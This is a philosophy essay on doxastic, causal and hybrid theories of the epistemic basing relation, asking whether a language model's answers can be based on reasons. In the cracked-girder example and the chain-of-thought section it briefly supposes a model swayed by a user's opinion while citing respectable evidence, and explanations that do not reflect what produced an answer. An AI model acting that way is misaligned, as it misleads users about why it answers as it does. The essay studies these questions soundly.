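# Must a language model believe that its reasons are good? Doxastic theories of the basing relation applied to model answers

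## What is it for a belief to be based on a reason, and why ask this about a language model?

In epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, the *basing relation* is the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. People often have a good reason for a belief but hold it for a different reason, so basing must require more than having both the belief and the reason. Philosophers disagree about what else it requires. According to doxastic theories, the person must also believe that the reason supports the belief. Philosophers developed these theories with humans in mind. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer questions and give reasons for their answers, and it is not obvious whether anything in them could meet this requirement.

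### Having a reason and believing for it

Ru Ye's *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* starts with two students, Anna and Barry. Both have done exceptionally well in the papers and exams for an epistemology course, so both have strong evidence that they will get an A, and both believe they will. Anna believes it because of the evidence, while Barry believes it because he hopes it is true. Her belief seems better than his, although her evidence is no better, so the fault in his belief must lie in how it is connected to his evidence.

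Epistemologists say that someone has *propositional justification* for a proposition when they have good enough reasons to believe it, whether or not they do. Someone has *doxastic justification* when they also believe it on the basis of those reasons. Anna has both kinds of justification, while Barry has only the propositional kind. Silva and Oliveira trace the distinction to Roderick Firth in 1978 in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*. In their example, someone knows that Simon said he would be home and that Simon is reliable. That person has propositional justification for believing that Simon is probably home, even if they never form the belief.

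Knowledge seems to depend on the difference too. Turri, in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, imagines two jurors who followed the same trial and both correctly believe that the defendant is guilty. Miss Knowit believes it because of the evidence, and Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious. Only Miss Knowit knows he is guilty. The distinction also appears in arguments about scepticism. Kevin McCain holds that the best explanation of our appearances is that they are true, and that this justifies us in believing what they present. McAllister (2026), in *Phenomenal Explanationism and Doxastic Justification*, replies that even if McCain has found a good reason, people do not ordinarily base their beliefs on it in the right way.

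Turri's main target, though, is the assumption that a belief based on a good reason is always doxastically justified. In his example, Mr Ponens and Mr Lacy both know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that the Spurs will play the Pistons. Both conclude that the Spurs will win. Ponens uses modus ponens, while Lacy uses a rule of his own that lets him infer any conclusion from any two premises. Turri stipulates that the premises cause both men's beliefs, and that both men think the premises are an impeccable reason for the conclusion. So Lacy's belief is based on an excellent reason, whether basing depends on causes, beliefs about reasons, or both. Turri holds that it still isn't justified, and it is hard to see how it could be. If he is right, a theory of basing settles which reason someone believes for, but not whether they used it well.

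### Three uses of the word "reason"

Much of the confusion about basing comes from the word "reason", which has several uses. Keeling (2022) separates them in *Believing for a Reason is (at Least) Nearly Self-Intimating*. Grey clouds are a reason *for believing* that it will rain because they count in favour of the belief, whether or not anyone holds it. A reason *why* Gael believes that a bridge is dangerous is that he is afraid of heights, which explains his belief but doesn't support it. Sally believes that it will rain *for the reason that* there are grey clouds, meaning that she goes by the clouds. Philosophers call these normative, explanatory and motivating reasons respectively, and basing concerns the motivating kind.

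One fact can play several of these parts. The clouds favour Sally's belief, and she also holds it on account of them. In other cases, no single fact plays them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes that she has been unfaithful. Her infidelity cannot favour the killing, because it never happened, and it might not have favoured the killing even if it had. Othello's belief that she was unfaithful explains the killing, but the reason he acts on is her supposed infidelity, not a fact about his own state of mind.

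Othello's case concerns action, but *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons* assumes that one account of motivating reasons applies to both action and belief. On that assumption, someone can also believe something for a reason that is false or that supports nothing. Some philosophers prefer to call Othello's consideration a merely apparent reason, but the choice of term matters little.

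### Causes, and beliefs about support

The causal theory is the most common analysis of basing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*. It holds that a belief is based on a reason when the reason causes or sustains the belief in an appropriate way. Anna's belief is based on her results because her knowledge of them caused it. Barry's results are equally good, but his belief is not based on them because they played no part in causing it.

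The causal account is appealing partly because, as Ye observes, the reason for which someone believes something should explain why they believe it, and a cause is the natural candidate for that explanation. The qualification "in an appropriate way" is needed because, as Bondy (2017) notes in *Epistemic basing relation*, a reason sometimes causes a belief by such a strange or indirect route that the belief is not based on it.

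According to the doxastic requirement, a belief that *p* is based on a reason R only if the believer also believes that R is a good reason for believing *p*, that is, that R supports *p*. We will call this further belief a *support belief* (the literature often says "meta-belief"). Anna's support belief would be that excellent papers and exams make an A likely. This belief is about coursework and grades, and she can have it without thinking about herself. It therefore differs from the *self-ascription* of a reason, which is the belief, or the statement, that one believes *p* for the reason R. Anna ascribes a reason to herself if she says "I think I'll get an A because of how my exams went".

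Philosophers who take the requirement seriously disagree about its role in basing. Adam Leite thinks that a suitable support belief is enough for basing even if R did nothing to cause the belief that *p* (a pure doxastic theory). Others, Ye among them, require both a causal link and a support belief (a conjunctive hybrid). Keith Korcz accepts either one, given some further conditions (a disjunctive hybrid). Bondy also mentions accounts that use neither. On one, a belief is based on R if the believer is disposed to revise it or give it up on losing R. Another appeals to what people would say in defence of the belief if asked for their reasons.

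### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number, its *weight*, that fixes how strongly one unit affects another. Training on an enormous quantity of text adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next, and further training on examples and human preferences enables it to hold a conversation. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) explains that the model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes how probable each possible next token is, given the sequence so far. One token is then added, and the longer sequence goes back in as input. This repeats until the answer is complete.

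Between receiving the input and making a prediction, the network computes *activations*, the numbers that its units take on while it processes a particular text. A mechanism called attention combines information from different tokens, so the numbers for the word "it" can come to reflect the noun that "it" stands for. The activations change with the text, while the weights ordinarily stay the same from one conversation to the next.

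A model's *context window* is the text it can take in at one time: the instructions, any documents, the user's messages, and whatever the model has written so far. What a user supplies there normally doesn't change the weights. It stays in the prompt and is gone once the request ends (Hernández-Lobato, 2026, *Infinite-Parameter LLMs*). In one experimental exception, a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights, and one edit made it 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 problems it had not seen (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*). But when an ordinary model answers a question about an obscure bridge, its general knowledge of bridges has to come from the weights, and the facts about that bridge have to come from the context.

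A model can state reasons at two different points. Many recent models write a *chain of thought* before they answer, a stretch of text in which they work through the question. The machinery is the same: *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) describes these models as running the same token-by-token loop as any other. Since the chain of thought becomes part of the input from which the answer is produced, it is at least in a position to affect the answer. (Whether its content does affect the answer in the way that a reader would suppose is another matter, and Millière and Buckner cite evidence for doubt.)

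An *after-the-fact explanation* is one the model writes after it has answered, typically because the user has asked "why?", so it cannot have helped to produce the answer. The model writes it from a context that includes the answer, and it gives a justification in ordinary terms, with no record of the model's activations. The lack of such a record is not by itself a flaw, since, as *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* observes, people who explain why they said something do not report on their neurons either.

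Millière and Buckner survey views on whether any of this amounts to belief, which range from "obviously not" to a fairly robust yes. Even if language models have ordinary first-order beliefs, about such things as girders and bridges, it doesn't follow that they have support beliefs as well. Someone could believe that a girder is cracked and that a bridge is unsafe without having any view about how the one bears on the other.

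### Why basing is a live question for models

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues from two sets of experiments that the outputs of language models systematically lack proper basing relations. In compiler optimisation (making programs run faster), only 41% of the model's hypotheses about what was going on were right, but its interventions had a success rate 31 percentage points higher. In hyperparameter tuning (choosing the settings for training another system), 90% of the explanations were right but only 60% of the actions worked. Chacón Sartori infers that the actions do not come from the explanations.

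The inference seems too quick. In one of the compiler cases the model recommended a change called vectorisation, and the program did run faster, but not because of the fall in cache misses (failed look-ups in fast memory) that the model had predicted. That is a mistake about the hardware. The model may still have recommended vectorisation for exactly that mistaken reason, much as Othello acted on an infidelity that never happened. And a correct diagnosis can perfectly well be someone's reason for a treatment that fails. Rates of success, for actions or for explanations, don't reveal what a given answer was based on. (Chacón Sartori's cases also concern actions at least as much as beliefs, and there are only two domains.)

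In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) come closer to the question of basing. They ask whether models that choose between two options merely imitate rationales or choose according to some systematic underlying structure. But this concerns what drives a choice, and a doxastic theorist would also want to know whether the model believes that its reasons are good.

### The cracked girder

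Suppose a user gives a language model an inspection report that describes cracks in the main girder of a bridge. The user, who is not an engineer, also mentions in passing that they expect the bridge to be unsafe, but gives no grounds for this. The model answers that the bridge is unsafe and cites the report. Call the fact that the girder is cracked R, the fact that the user expects the bridge to be unsafe H, and the claim that the bridge is unsafe *p*.

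R strongly supports *p*, while H, coming from this user, supports it very little. So the model has propositional justification for *p*. But H was also in the context window and may have separately influenced the answer. If training has left the model inclined to agree with users, H might explain its belief in the way that Gael's fear of heights explains his. Or the model might treat H as evidence, on the assumption that the user might know something, in which case H could be a reason for which it believes *p*, though a poor one.

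The model's belief might be based on R alone, on H alone, on both, or on neither. In a similar case from Neta's *Basing Is Conjuring*, a woman named So-Hyun sees a Chinese Crested dog. She recalls that hairless dogs of that appearance are typically Chinese Crested, and at the same moment a friend points to the dog and calls it one. She has two independent reasons for her belief, but having them does not determine whether she believes for one of them or for both.

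The model cited the report, but it would be natural to do so in any of these cases, since the report is the respectable thing to cite. Silva and Oliveira recount an argument by Jonathan Schaffer, who imagines a "debasing demon" that makes its victims believe things on a blind guess while leaving them with the impression that they relied on what they saw. A person in that position would sincerely cite the evidence.

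The causal and doxastic theories differ on what would make R, and not H, the reason for which the model believes *p*. On the causal theory, the report must have produced the belief, or must now sustain it, in an appropriate way, and the user's remark must not. On a pure doxastic theory, the model must believe that cracks in a main girder support the conclusion that the bridge is unsafe, and must have no such belief about the user's expectation. On that theory, a model that believed both things supported *p* would believe *p* for both reasons, even if the remark had made no difference to its answer.

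## Why think that believing a reason is good makes it your reason?

A pure doxastic theory allows a belief to be based on a reason that had no influence on it. The case that first persuaded people of this comes from Keith Lehrer, who imagined a lawyer whose faith in fortune-telling cards convinces him that his client is innocent of the last of eight murders. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument that does show this, and he sees that it is good. His emotions stop the argument from affecting his belief, which he still holds only because of the cards, but Lehrer thought the argument gave the lawyer knowledge. According to *Epistemic Reasons II*, a survey of the field, the case led both Lehrer and Joseph Tolliver to pure doxastic views, though many others, including Alvin Goldman, find it unconvincing.

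### Tolliver's definition and the pendulum

Tolliver (1982), in *Basing Beliefs on Reasons*, argued that the causal analyses of David Armstrong and Marshall Swain were too strong in some cases and too weak in others. His own analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in full, makes no mention of causes. Someone bases the belief that *p* on R at a given time if and only if, at that time:

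1. they believe *p* and they believe R;
2. they believe that the truth of R is evidence for the truth of *p*;
3. where *h* is the likelihood they now give to *p*, coming to believe R for the first time would make them more confident that the likelihood of *p* is at least *h*.

Clause 2 is the support belief. Clause 3 is harder to take in, because it concerns how confident someone is about a likelihood, which is one step up from how likely they think *p* is. (One effect of the extra step is that R can pass the test by making someone surer of their estimate without raising it.)

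Tolliver needed the third clause to handle a counterexample he had raised against Swain. Swain held, roughly, that a belief is based on R if R caused it, or would have caused it in the absence of the actual causes. Take a physics student who measures the length of a pendulum and calculates its period, the time it takes to swing there and back. She bases her belief about the period on her belief about the length, not the other way round. But she knows that the calculation works in both directions. Without her measurement to support her belief about the length, her belief about the period would have supported it instead. So Swain's theory wrongly implies that her belief about the length is based on her belief about the period. Clauses 1 and 2 alone would give the same wrong result, since she holds both beliefs and thinks that each is evidence for the other.

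Here is a numerical example of how clause 3 is meant to help. Suppose the student measures the pendulum's length as 1 metre. The formula 2π√(*L*/*g*), where *L* is the length and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (about 9.8 metres per second squared), gives a period of about 2 seconds. She trusts the formula completely and her tape measure fairly well, so she is 95% confident in the length and 95% confident in the period.

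To check whether her belief about the period is based on the length, we take *p* to be "the period is 2 seconds", R to be "the length is 1 metre", and *h* to be 95%. Before she measured anything, she had no idea what the period was, and she would have given a probability of, say, 5% to the claim that a period of exactly 2 seconds was as much as 95% likely. Learning the length raises that 5% to, say, 80%, so clause 3 is satisfied.

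In the reverse case, she has measured the length but has not yet calculated the period, and she is already 80% confident that the likelihood of a 1-metre length is at least 95%. She then does the calculation and comes to believe that the period is 2 seconds. Because she got that figure from the length, it gives her no new information about the length, and her confidence stays at 80%. Clause 3 fails, and her belief about the length is not based on the period.

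That is the right result, but I am not sure Tolliver can claim it, because clause 3 doesn't specify *how* she would come to believe R. If she had timed the pendulum with a stopwatch, a period of 2 seconds would have been new evidence about the length, and her confidence would have gone up. To get the right result, Tolliver has to suppose that she learns the period as she actually did, by working it out from the length. But then the definition seems to make the direction of basing depend on the order in which she drew her inferences, which is the sort of fact a causal theorist would appeal to.

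### The man with holes in his lawn

The best arguments for accepting clause 2 that do not depend on Lehrer's lawyer are in Leite's *Believing One's Reasons Are Good*. Leite imagines a man who claims that his lawn has moles. When someone asks why he thinks so, the man mentions holes, hillocks and collapsed tunnels. When they ask whether these are good reasons for thinking that a lawn has moles, he replies that he has no idea.

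Leite finds this so bizarre that he can't fully imagine a competent adult saying it without joking. He argues that anyone who sincerely offers R when asked for their reasons is committed to R being a good reason. Although holes and tunnels are excellent evidence of moles, if the man has no view about whether they are, he hasn't even attempted to defend his belief.

Leite takes up a related point that Judith Thomson made in 1965 about the word "so". Thomson argued that someone who says "*p*, so *q*" must believe that *p* is a reason for *q*, because "so" rules out a guess. Without that belief, for all the speaker knows it would be an accident if *q* were true, and his "conclusion" is not a conclusion.

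One objection is that someone whose mind reliably moves from beliefs about holes to beliefs about moles is surely better off than a lucky guesser, whatever they think about evidence. Leite accepts this, and also that a cognitive scientist might have good reason to call the transition an inference. He insists only that it would still seem like a guess to the man himself, and that the man would not be drawing a conclusion in the way people do when they deliberate. I think Leite is right about deliberation, but most beliefs don't come from deliberation, and the objection is stronger for those beliefs.

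Leite also compares belief with action, using an example of Carl Ginet's. You get up from the table in a noisy restaurant and tell your companion to finish your dessert. Your companion doesn't hear you but eats it anyway. They were entitled to eat it, but they are still open to criticism because they didn't know that. Leite thinks a believer who has excellent evidence is likewise open to criticism if they don't regard it as evidence.

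All these arguments are for the claim that R isn't your reason unless you regard it as a reason. They don't show that regarding it as a reason is enough. Ye and the Stanford Encyclopedia both count Leite among those who think it is enough, but this is a mistake, or at least it doesn't fit the paper they both cite. In that paper, Leite says that his driver's licence shows an address in the United States, and that he takes this to be evidence that he lives there. He also believes that he lives there, but he doesn't base this belief on the licence, even though he has the support belief.

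The licence would become his reason, according to Leite, if he explicitly inferred from it that he lives in the United States or sincerely appealed to it to justify his belief. Leite thinks a sincere appeal can make a consideration one's *current* reason, even if it had nothing to do with how one came to hold the belief. Jewell (2015), in *Believing for Reasons*, discusses Gilbert Harman's example of Albert, a student who expects to fail his ethics course because he once gave a speech in favour of existentialism and his professor hates existentialism. Albert has also failed the midterm exam, but this has never struck him as a reason to expect to fail the course. If someone asked him to justify his belief, he would see for the first time that it was one, and he would sincerely cite it. On Leite's view, the exam could become Albert's reason at that point, but it wasn't his reason before.

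On Leite's account, people can acquire a reason by citing it because basing a belief on a reason means taking on a commitment. The standing of the belief then depends on whether the reason is good. People take on such commitments through what they sincerely say and conclude, not through whatever caused the belief. Leite sets aside "cases of irrationality", which is quite a large exception. He notes that self-deception can lead someone to deny that a belief is based on the considerations it is in fact based on.

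### Setiya's simpler theory

On Kieran Setiya's account, as Jewell sets it out, believing *p* for the reason that R is nothing more than believing *p*, believing R, and having the support belief that R is evidence that *p*. Setiya (2013) argues in *Epistemic agency* that although we believe things for reasons and our beliefs change over time, we are not active in believing or inferring in any further sense. This seems to leave no place for Leite's commitments.

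Setiya points out that it would be very odd to say "*p*, and R is evidence that *p*, but I don't believe *p* even partly because I believe R". The oddity resembles that of "It's raining, but I don't believe that it's raining", which philosophers call Moore's paradox. His theory explains the oddity because it implies that anyone in a position to assert the first part of the sentence already believes *p* for the reason that R, so the last part is false. He also argues from how people answer the question "Why do you believe that?" If I answer by citing R as evidence, he says, there can be no doubt that R is among my reasons.

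Jewell is not persuaded by either argument. Drawing on Eugene Chislenko, he notes that even if nobody can coherently *assert* the odd sentence, someone might still be in the state it describes. People can be wrong about their own minds, so someone could believe that it is raining and also believe, mistakenly, that they don't believe it. To answer the argument from the question "why?", Jewell borrows a case from Robert Audi. A woman sincerely cites R as her evidence for *p*, but she would not reconsider *p* if she learned that R was false. Apart from citing R, she never thinks about it, infers nothing from it, and doesn't care whether it is true. She is irrational, but people can be irrational, and it is hard to believe that R is the reason for which she believes *p*.

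The most interesting disagreement is over one of Setiya's own examples. He believes that he was born in Hull, and that he has evidence for this because his passport lists Hull as his birthplace. He concedes that in one sense he surely doesn't hold the belief because of the passport, but he thinks he does in the sense that matters for believing for a reason. Leite's driver's licence example is similar, but Leite reaches the opposite verdict. I lean weakly towards Leite, though Jewell is willing to accept Setiya's verdict about the passport. After all, if Setiya's memory of the distant past became unreliable, the passport might keep his belief justified.

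Jewell therefore looks for a case in which someone does not hold a belief because of the supposed reason, in any sense of "because". In his example, he believes that Steven, whom he knows, went to court yesterday. When a co-worker wonders whether anyone Jewell knows went to court yesterday, he infers from his belief about Steven that someone did. He then notices that this conclusion is weak evidence that Steven went. If he knew fifty people, each with an independent 1% chance of going to court that day, learning that at least one of them had gone would raise Steven's chance from 1% to about 2.5%. Jewell now believes that Steven went to court, that someone he knows went to court, and that the latter is evidence of the former. Setiya's theory therefore implies that Jewell's reason for believing that Steven went is that someone he knows went, which is clearly backwards, because he inferred the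 general claim from his belief about Steven.

This case also has the same structure as the pendulum case. Steven's trip to court corresponds to the length, and the fact that someone went to the period that the student worked out from it. Tolliver's third clause would give the right answer if we let him hold fixed how Jewell learned that someone went, but Setiya's theory has no equivalent of that clause.

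Jewell thinks the deepest problem would remain even with such a clause. The reason for which someone believes something is supposed to explain why they believe it. But a person can have several attitudes whose contents fit together without any of them explaining any other. I might believe that the ice is thin, believe that this is a reason to be afraid of falling in, and be afraid of falling in, and yet my fear might have nothing to do with how thin the ice is, perhaps because I am afraid of all frozen lakes. It is hard to see why three beliefs should be any different. Setiya could insist that whenever someone has the three beliefs, the belief in R explains the belief that *p*, but Jewell finds no independent evidence for that, and the case of Steven is evidence against it.

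### "R supports *p*" and two other beliefs

Discussions of doxastic theories often use "meta-belief" for several different things. In the case of the cracked girder, someone who thinks that the bridge is unsafe might also believe any of the following:

- Cracks in the main girder support the conclusion that the bridge is unsafe.
- The cracks are a good reason for my belief that the bridge is unsafe.
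- I believe that the bridge is unsafe because of the cracks.

The belief about what cracks are evidence for is a support belief, and it is entirely about girders and bridges. Leite points out that beliefs about evidential support generally aren't higher-order beliefs, because they need not refer to anyone's beliefs. An engineer could accept that such cracks are a sign of danger while having no opinion about this particular bridge.

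To think that the cracks are a good reason for *my belief*, on the other hand, I have to think of myself as having that belief and appraise it. When I say "I believe it because of the cracks", I am attributing a reason to myself. That statement can be false even if I know that the cracks are an excellent reason, for instance if I was really going by what someone told me, and it can be true even if the reason is a terrible one.

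Tolliver's clause 2 and Setiya's theory require only a support belief. Leite sometimes writes of believing that R is a good reason for one's belief, but he assumes that anyone who believes this at least believes that R supports *p*, and he states his requirement in terms of support. Requiring people to appraise their own beliefs is closer to a view that Neta, in *The Basing Relation* (2019), calls representationalism, on which basing a belief on something consists in representing it as justifying the belief.

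None of these theories makes self-ascription a condition of basing. A hybrid theory of Audi's, which *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* (Korcz 1997) discusses at length, comes closest. Among many other conditions, it requires that the believer be disposed to attribute their belief to the reason. Self-ascription enters Leite's account differently. When the man answers "Why do you believe that?" with "Because of the holes", he is naturally heard as ascribing a reason to himself, and his answer can help to make the holes his reason. But the answer commits him to a claim about holes and moles.

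The pure doxastic theories of Tolliver and Setiya require less self-knowledge than their critics sometimes suggest, because someone could meet the requirement without thinking about their own mind at all. The requirement may still be too much for small children, and *What the tortoise should do* (2024) raises the further worry that principles linking reasons to beliefs lead to a regress.

### Reasons that the believer doesn't know about

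Tolliver and Setiya both hold that the support belief is necessary for basing as well as sufficient, given their other conditions. This looks doubtful if people can believe things for reasons they are unaware of. Korcz imagines a bar that exposes its customers to subliminal messages that it sells hot pretzels. Many of them come to believe this without knowing why. Korcz suggests that if a customer responds reliably to such messages, we might say that she knows the bar sells pretzels and that her belief is based on the messages. But she has no beliefs about the messages, so she doesn't believe that they support anything.

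A doxastic theorist can reply that the messages are only a reason *why* she believes it, like Gael's fear of heights. Her reliability might be enough for knowledge, but it doesn't follow that she knows *on the basis of a reason*, which is the point in dispute. I think this reply works for the pretzels. A more general defence of the theories is that people can have a support belief without being aware of it. Leite allows that repression can lead people to falsely deny that they take certain considerations to be reasons.

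In another of Korcz's examples, a man called Wiley has read so much about roadrunners, and looked at so many pictures of them, that his head is full of images of them. Driving through the desert, he sees a blur cross the road and believes he has seen a roadrunner. His belief is really based on his knowledge that any small blur in that desert is probably a roadrunner. But he thinks he saw the bird clearly, and would say so if asked.

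Korcz uses Wiley against Audi's requirement that believers be disposed to attribute their beliefs to their reasons, and against that requirement the case is a good one. It is much less clear that it refutes Tolliver or Setiya. Wiley does believe that a blur in that desert is good evidence of a roadrunner. What he gets wrong is the self-ascription, and their theories don't ask for one. (They do require him to believe that there was a blur, and it is not obvious that he still does.)

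Korcz's advertising example worries me most. He imagines getting caught up in a Pepsi commercial and coming to believe that Pepsi is good because he believes the advertisements are so clever. If asked why he thought so, he would talk excitedly about the advertisements, so he is well aware of R. But he has never formed the belief that clever advertisements are a sign of good soda, and if he considered it, he would see at once that it was ridiculous and stop treating them as a reason. It seems natural to say that the advertisements are his reason, and a bad one, *until* he considers whether they support his belief.

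Leite could say that the advertisements become the television viewer's reason only when he sincerely cites them, and that citing them commits him to their being good evidence, whether or not he has thought about it. (Leite leaves open whether offering a reason creates this commitment or requires that it already exist.) But Tolliver and Setiya require the viewer to actually believe that the advertisements support what he believes, and he doesn't seem to have that belief.

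### Ezekiel and the cult leader

The standard counterexample to the claim that a support belief is enough to make a reason yours concerns Ezekiel, a member of a religious cult who believes whatever its leader, Exidor, tells him. In one of its two versions, which Korcz gave in 1997, Exidor announces that Ezekiel bases all his beliefs on his faith in God, and Ezekiel believes him. Ezekiel could obviously be wrong. But his belief is a self-ascription, a belief about what his reasons are, and neither Tolliver nor Setiya holds that believing something is your reason makes it your reason, so both can agree that he is mistaken.

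The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia is more of a threat. In it, Exidor claims that Ezekiel's faith in God is *a good reason* for all the rest of his beliefs. Ezekiel accepts this, so he does now seem to have an enormous number of support beliefs. Suppose he looked up his train in the timetable and so believes that it leaves at nine. According to Setiya's theory, he now also believes this for the reason that God exists. The same goes for his beliefs about the weather, his shoe size and the capital of France. They all acquired a new reason the moment he accepted Exidor's claim, although nothing else about how he holds them has changed.

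Tolliver's third clause would rule out Ezekiel's case if coming to believe in God for the first time wouldn't make him more confident that nine o'clock is at least as likely as he now thinks. It wouldn't if he is only repeating Exidor's words, although one might then doubt that he has the support belief at all. But if he sincerely takes God's existence to be evidence about the train, it presumably would make him more confident, unless he was already as confident as he could be. We can use clause 3 to tell which of two beliefs came from the other in the pendulum case, but it doesn't exclude a support belief that is sincere but silly.

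Setiya might accept the result. If Ezekiel regards God's existence as evidence about the train, he might well mention it when someone asks why he expects the train at nine, and perhaps we should take him at his word. I have some sympathy with this once Ezekiel has started to rely on his new evidence, for example by becoming less sure about the train when his faith wavers. But on Setiya's theory, God's existence becomes Ezekiel's reason as soon as he believes what Exidor says, even if he hasn't started to rely on it.

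Leite can handle this case better, because Ezekiel hasn't yet inferred anything from God's existence or used it to defend any of his other beliefs. It therefore isn't his reason for expecting the train at nine, just as the driver's licence isn't Leite's reason for thinking that he lives in the United States. If Ezekiel later cited it sincerely, Leite would have to say either that it had become Ezekiel's reason or that this was one of the cases of irrationality that Leite had set aside. Korcz's own solution is to require that the support belief come from the reason and the belief that it is about, which rules out Ezekiel's because he got it from Exidor.

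## How do hybrid theories combine causes with beliefs about support?

Ezekiel came to believe that God's existence supports his belief about the train, but he went on thinking about trains exactly as before. One remedy is to keep the support belief as a requirement and put the causal requirement back beside it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Helen Longino and Robert Audi both held conjunctive theories of this kind. (Keith Korcz wrote the Encyclopedia's entry, and he seems to have changed his mind about Longino. In his 1997 survey, Korcz counted her among those who think that a suitable support belief is enough. Gibbs (2019), in *Basing for the Bayesian*, sides with the later reading.)

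### Audi on being guided by a reason

Audi's theory is much the more detailed of the two. It covers only beliefs that rest on other beliefs, since Audi thinks that people can believe what they see without any view about how seeing supports believing. On his definition, which Korcz quotes in full, someone believes *p* for the reason R if and only if:

1. they believe *p* and they believe R;
2. they believe that some relation of support, such as implying, confirming or explaining, holds between R and *p*;
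3. the belief in R and the belief about support together fully explain why they believe *p*;
4. they are disposed to attribute their belief to those two beliefs, without first having to search for reasons;
5. it is no accident that those two beliefs produce or sustain the belief that *p*;
6. they do not do so through an "alien intermediary".

Audi distinguishes beliefs that a reason *guides* from beliefs that are merely its effects. He argues that guidance is selective. Someone who believes that their car's brakes squeak will readily conclude that the brakes are worn, but won't conclude that they themselves are being a nuisance unless they also think that squeaky brakes are enough to make someone a nuisance. Audi thinks the belief about support explains why the person draws one conclusion and not the other.

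Korcz replies that causes can be selective without a support belief. The belief that a mug is blue has a particular role in someone's thinking, which their other beliefs about mugs and colours constrain. If it could cause any belief at all, it would no longer be the belief that the mug is blue. This seems right, but selectivity was probably the wrong test anyway. Gael's fear of heights is also selective, since it makes him think that bridges are dangerous but not that brakes are worn, yet it doesn't guide his belief about bridges in Audi's sense.

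Clauses 5 and 6 are meant to exclude cases in which R causes the belief in the wrong way. Audi gives examples of such cases but no general account of what makes an intermediary alien. Clause 3 also leaves open how the belief in R and the belief about support work together. Ye tries to answer both questions with a single theory.

### Ye on why the reason causes the belief

In Alvin Plantinga's standard example of a deviant causal chain, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he drops his tea, and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not his reason for that belief.

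Ye rejects the suggestions that the causal chain through the teacup should have been shorter or should have stayed inside the man's mind. An extra link doesn't prevent basing. If someone infers "*p* and *q*" from "*p* and *q* and *r*", and then infers *p*, their belief that *p* is still based on the belief they started from. The chain also need not stay inside the mind, because all thinking presumably involves the firing of neurons, which is no more a step in anyone's reasoning than a falling teacup is.

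John Turri had suggested instead that the reason must cause the belief in a way that manifests one of the believer's cognitive habits, which a freak accident with tea does not. Ye replies with the case of Joe, who always runs when he believes he is late for class, and always believes he is running when he is. Joe therefore has a habit of believing that he is running whenever he believes that he is late, but his being late is not his reason for believing that he is running.

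Ye concludes that these proposals all look in the wrong place. They describe *how* R leads to the belief, when what matters is *why* it does:

> A belief that *p* is based on R if and only if R causes the belief, and R causes it because the person believes that R supports *p*.

On Ye's theory, Causation Caused by Believing, a belief is based on a reason only if the reason causes the belief because the person believes that the reason supports it. This "because" is also causal. Plantinga's man doesn't believe that seeing Sylvia is evidence that his leg is sore, and Joe doesn't believe that being late is evidence that he is running, so neither case counts as basing.

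A belief can cause one thing to cause another. When pressing a switch turns on a lamp, the press is the *triggering cause*, and whatever set up the wiring so that a press would have this effect is the *structuring cause*. Ye takes this distinction from Fred Dretske and illustrates it with a computer mouse and the engineers who built the computer. Similarly, suppose an engineer reads that a bridge's main girder is cracked and concludes that the bridge is unsafe. Learning about the cracks triggers her conclusion, and her belief that such cracks are dangerous is the structuring cause, because it had set her up to draw that conclusion.

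On Ye's view, the support belief can form during the reasoning. Suppose someone infers B from A and a moment later infers C from B. They may not notice at first that A has anything to do with C. They need only take A to support C by the time they reach C.

### The excited perspirer

On a simpler theory that leaves out structuring, a belief is based on R if R and the support belief cause it together, each making its own contribution. Ye calls this Joint Causation and finds something close to it in Paul Moser's work.

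Ye objects that Joint Causation can't distinguish a reason from the background belief that lets it count as one. When someone infers *q* from "*p*" and "if *p* then *q*", those two beliefs are their reasons, but their acceptance of the rule of inference isn't a further premise. If every contributing belief were just another cause, it would be hard to explain why the rule isn't a premise too. On Ye's theory, the premises are triggering causes and the acceptance of the rule is a structuring cause.

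The other objection is a counterexample in which someone believes that the room is hot (R) and that this supports the conclusion that they are perspiring (*p*). Together, the two beliefs make them so excited that they perspire, and they notice it. R and the support belief have then jointly caused the belief that *p*, but the heat of the room is not the reason for which they hold it. A defender of Joint Causation could add a further belief, that R and the support belief together support *p*, but Ye thinks this would start an infinite regress.

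It is less clear that Ye's own theory escapes this problem. Someone might be so delighted to have worked out that heat is evidence of perspiring that the thought of a hot room now always excites them. They think that the room is hot, become excited, perspire, and notice it. The thought about the heat is the trigger, and the support belief set them up to react this way. Both of Ye's conditions seem to hold, although the person bases their belief that they are perspiring on their damp shirt, not on the heat. Ye could require the support belief to structure the reaction in an appropriate way, but the theory was supposed to replace the phrase "in an appropriate way".

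Such cases may do only limited damage. They are much stranger than the spilled tea case, and they don't threaten the claim that both of Ye's conditions are *necessary*, which matters most for the cracked girder case.

### Proper basing

Turri's Mr Lacy had excellent premises but an absurd rule for using them. Ye thinks such beliefs are flawed because they are based on good reasons but not *properly* based on them. Proper basing requires the support belief itself to be justified.

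Ye adapts another of Turri's examples. A detective has fingerprints and witness statements that strongly support the suspect's guilt. He believes that they support it, and because of this they lead him to conclude that the suspect is guilty. But he believes that the evidence points to the suspect only because he read this in his tea leaves. His belief in the suspect's guilt is based on good evidence, but he has no justification for thinking that the evidence is good.

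This account also gives Ye an argument that to take R as supporting *p* is to have a belief, and not just to be disposed to believe *p* given R. An unreliable disposition to trust tea leaves would be enough to explain what is wrong with the tea-leaf detective, but Ye thinks dispositions alone can't explain a different sort of case.

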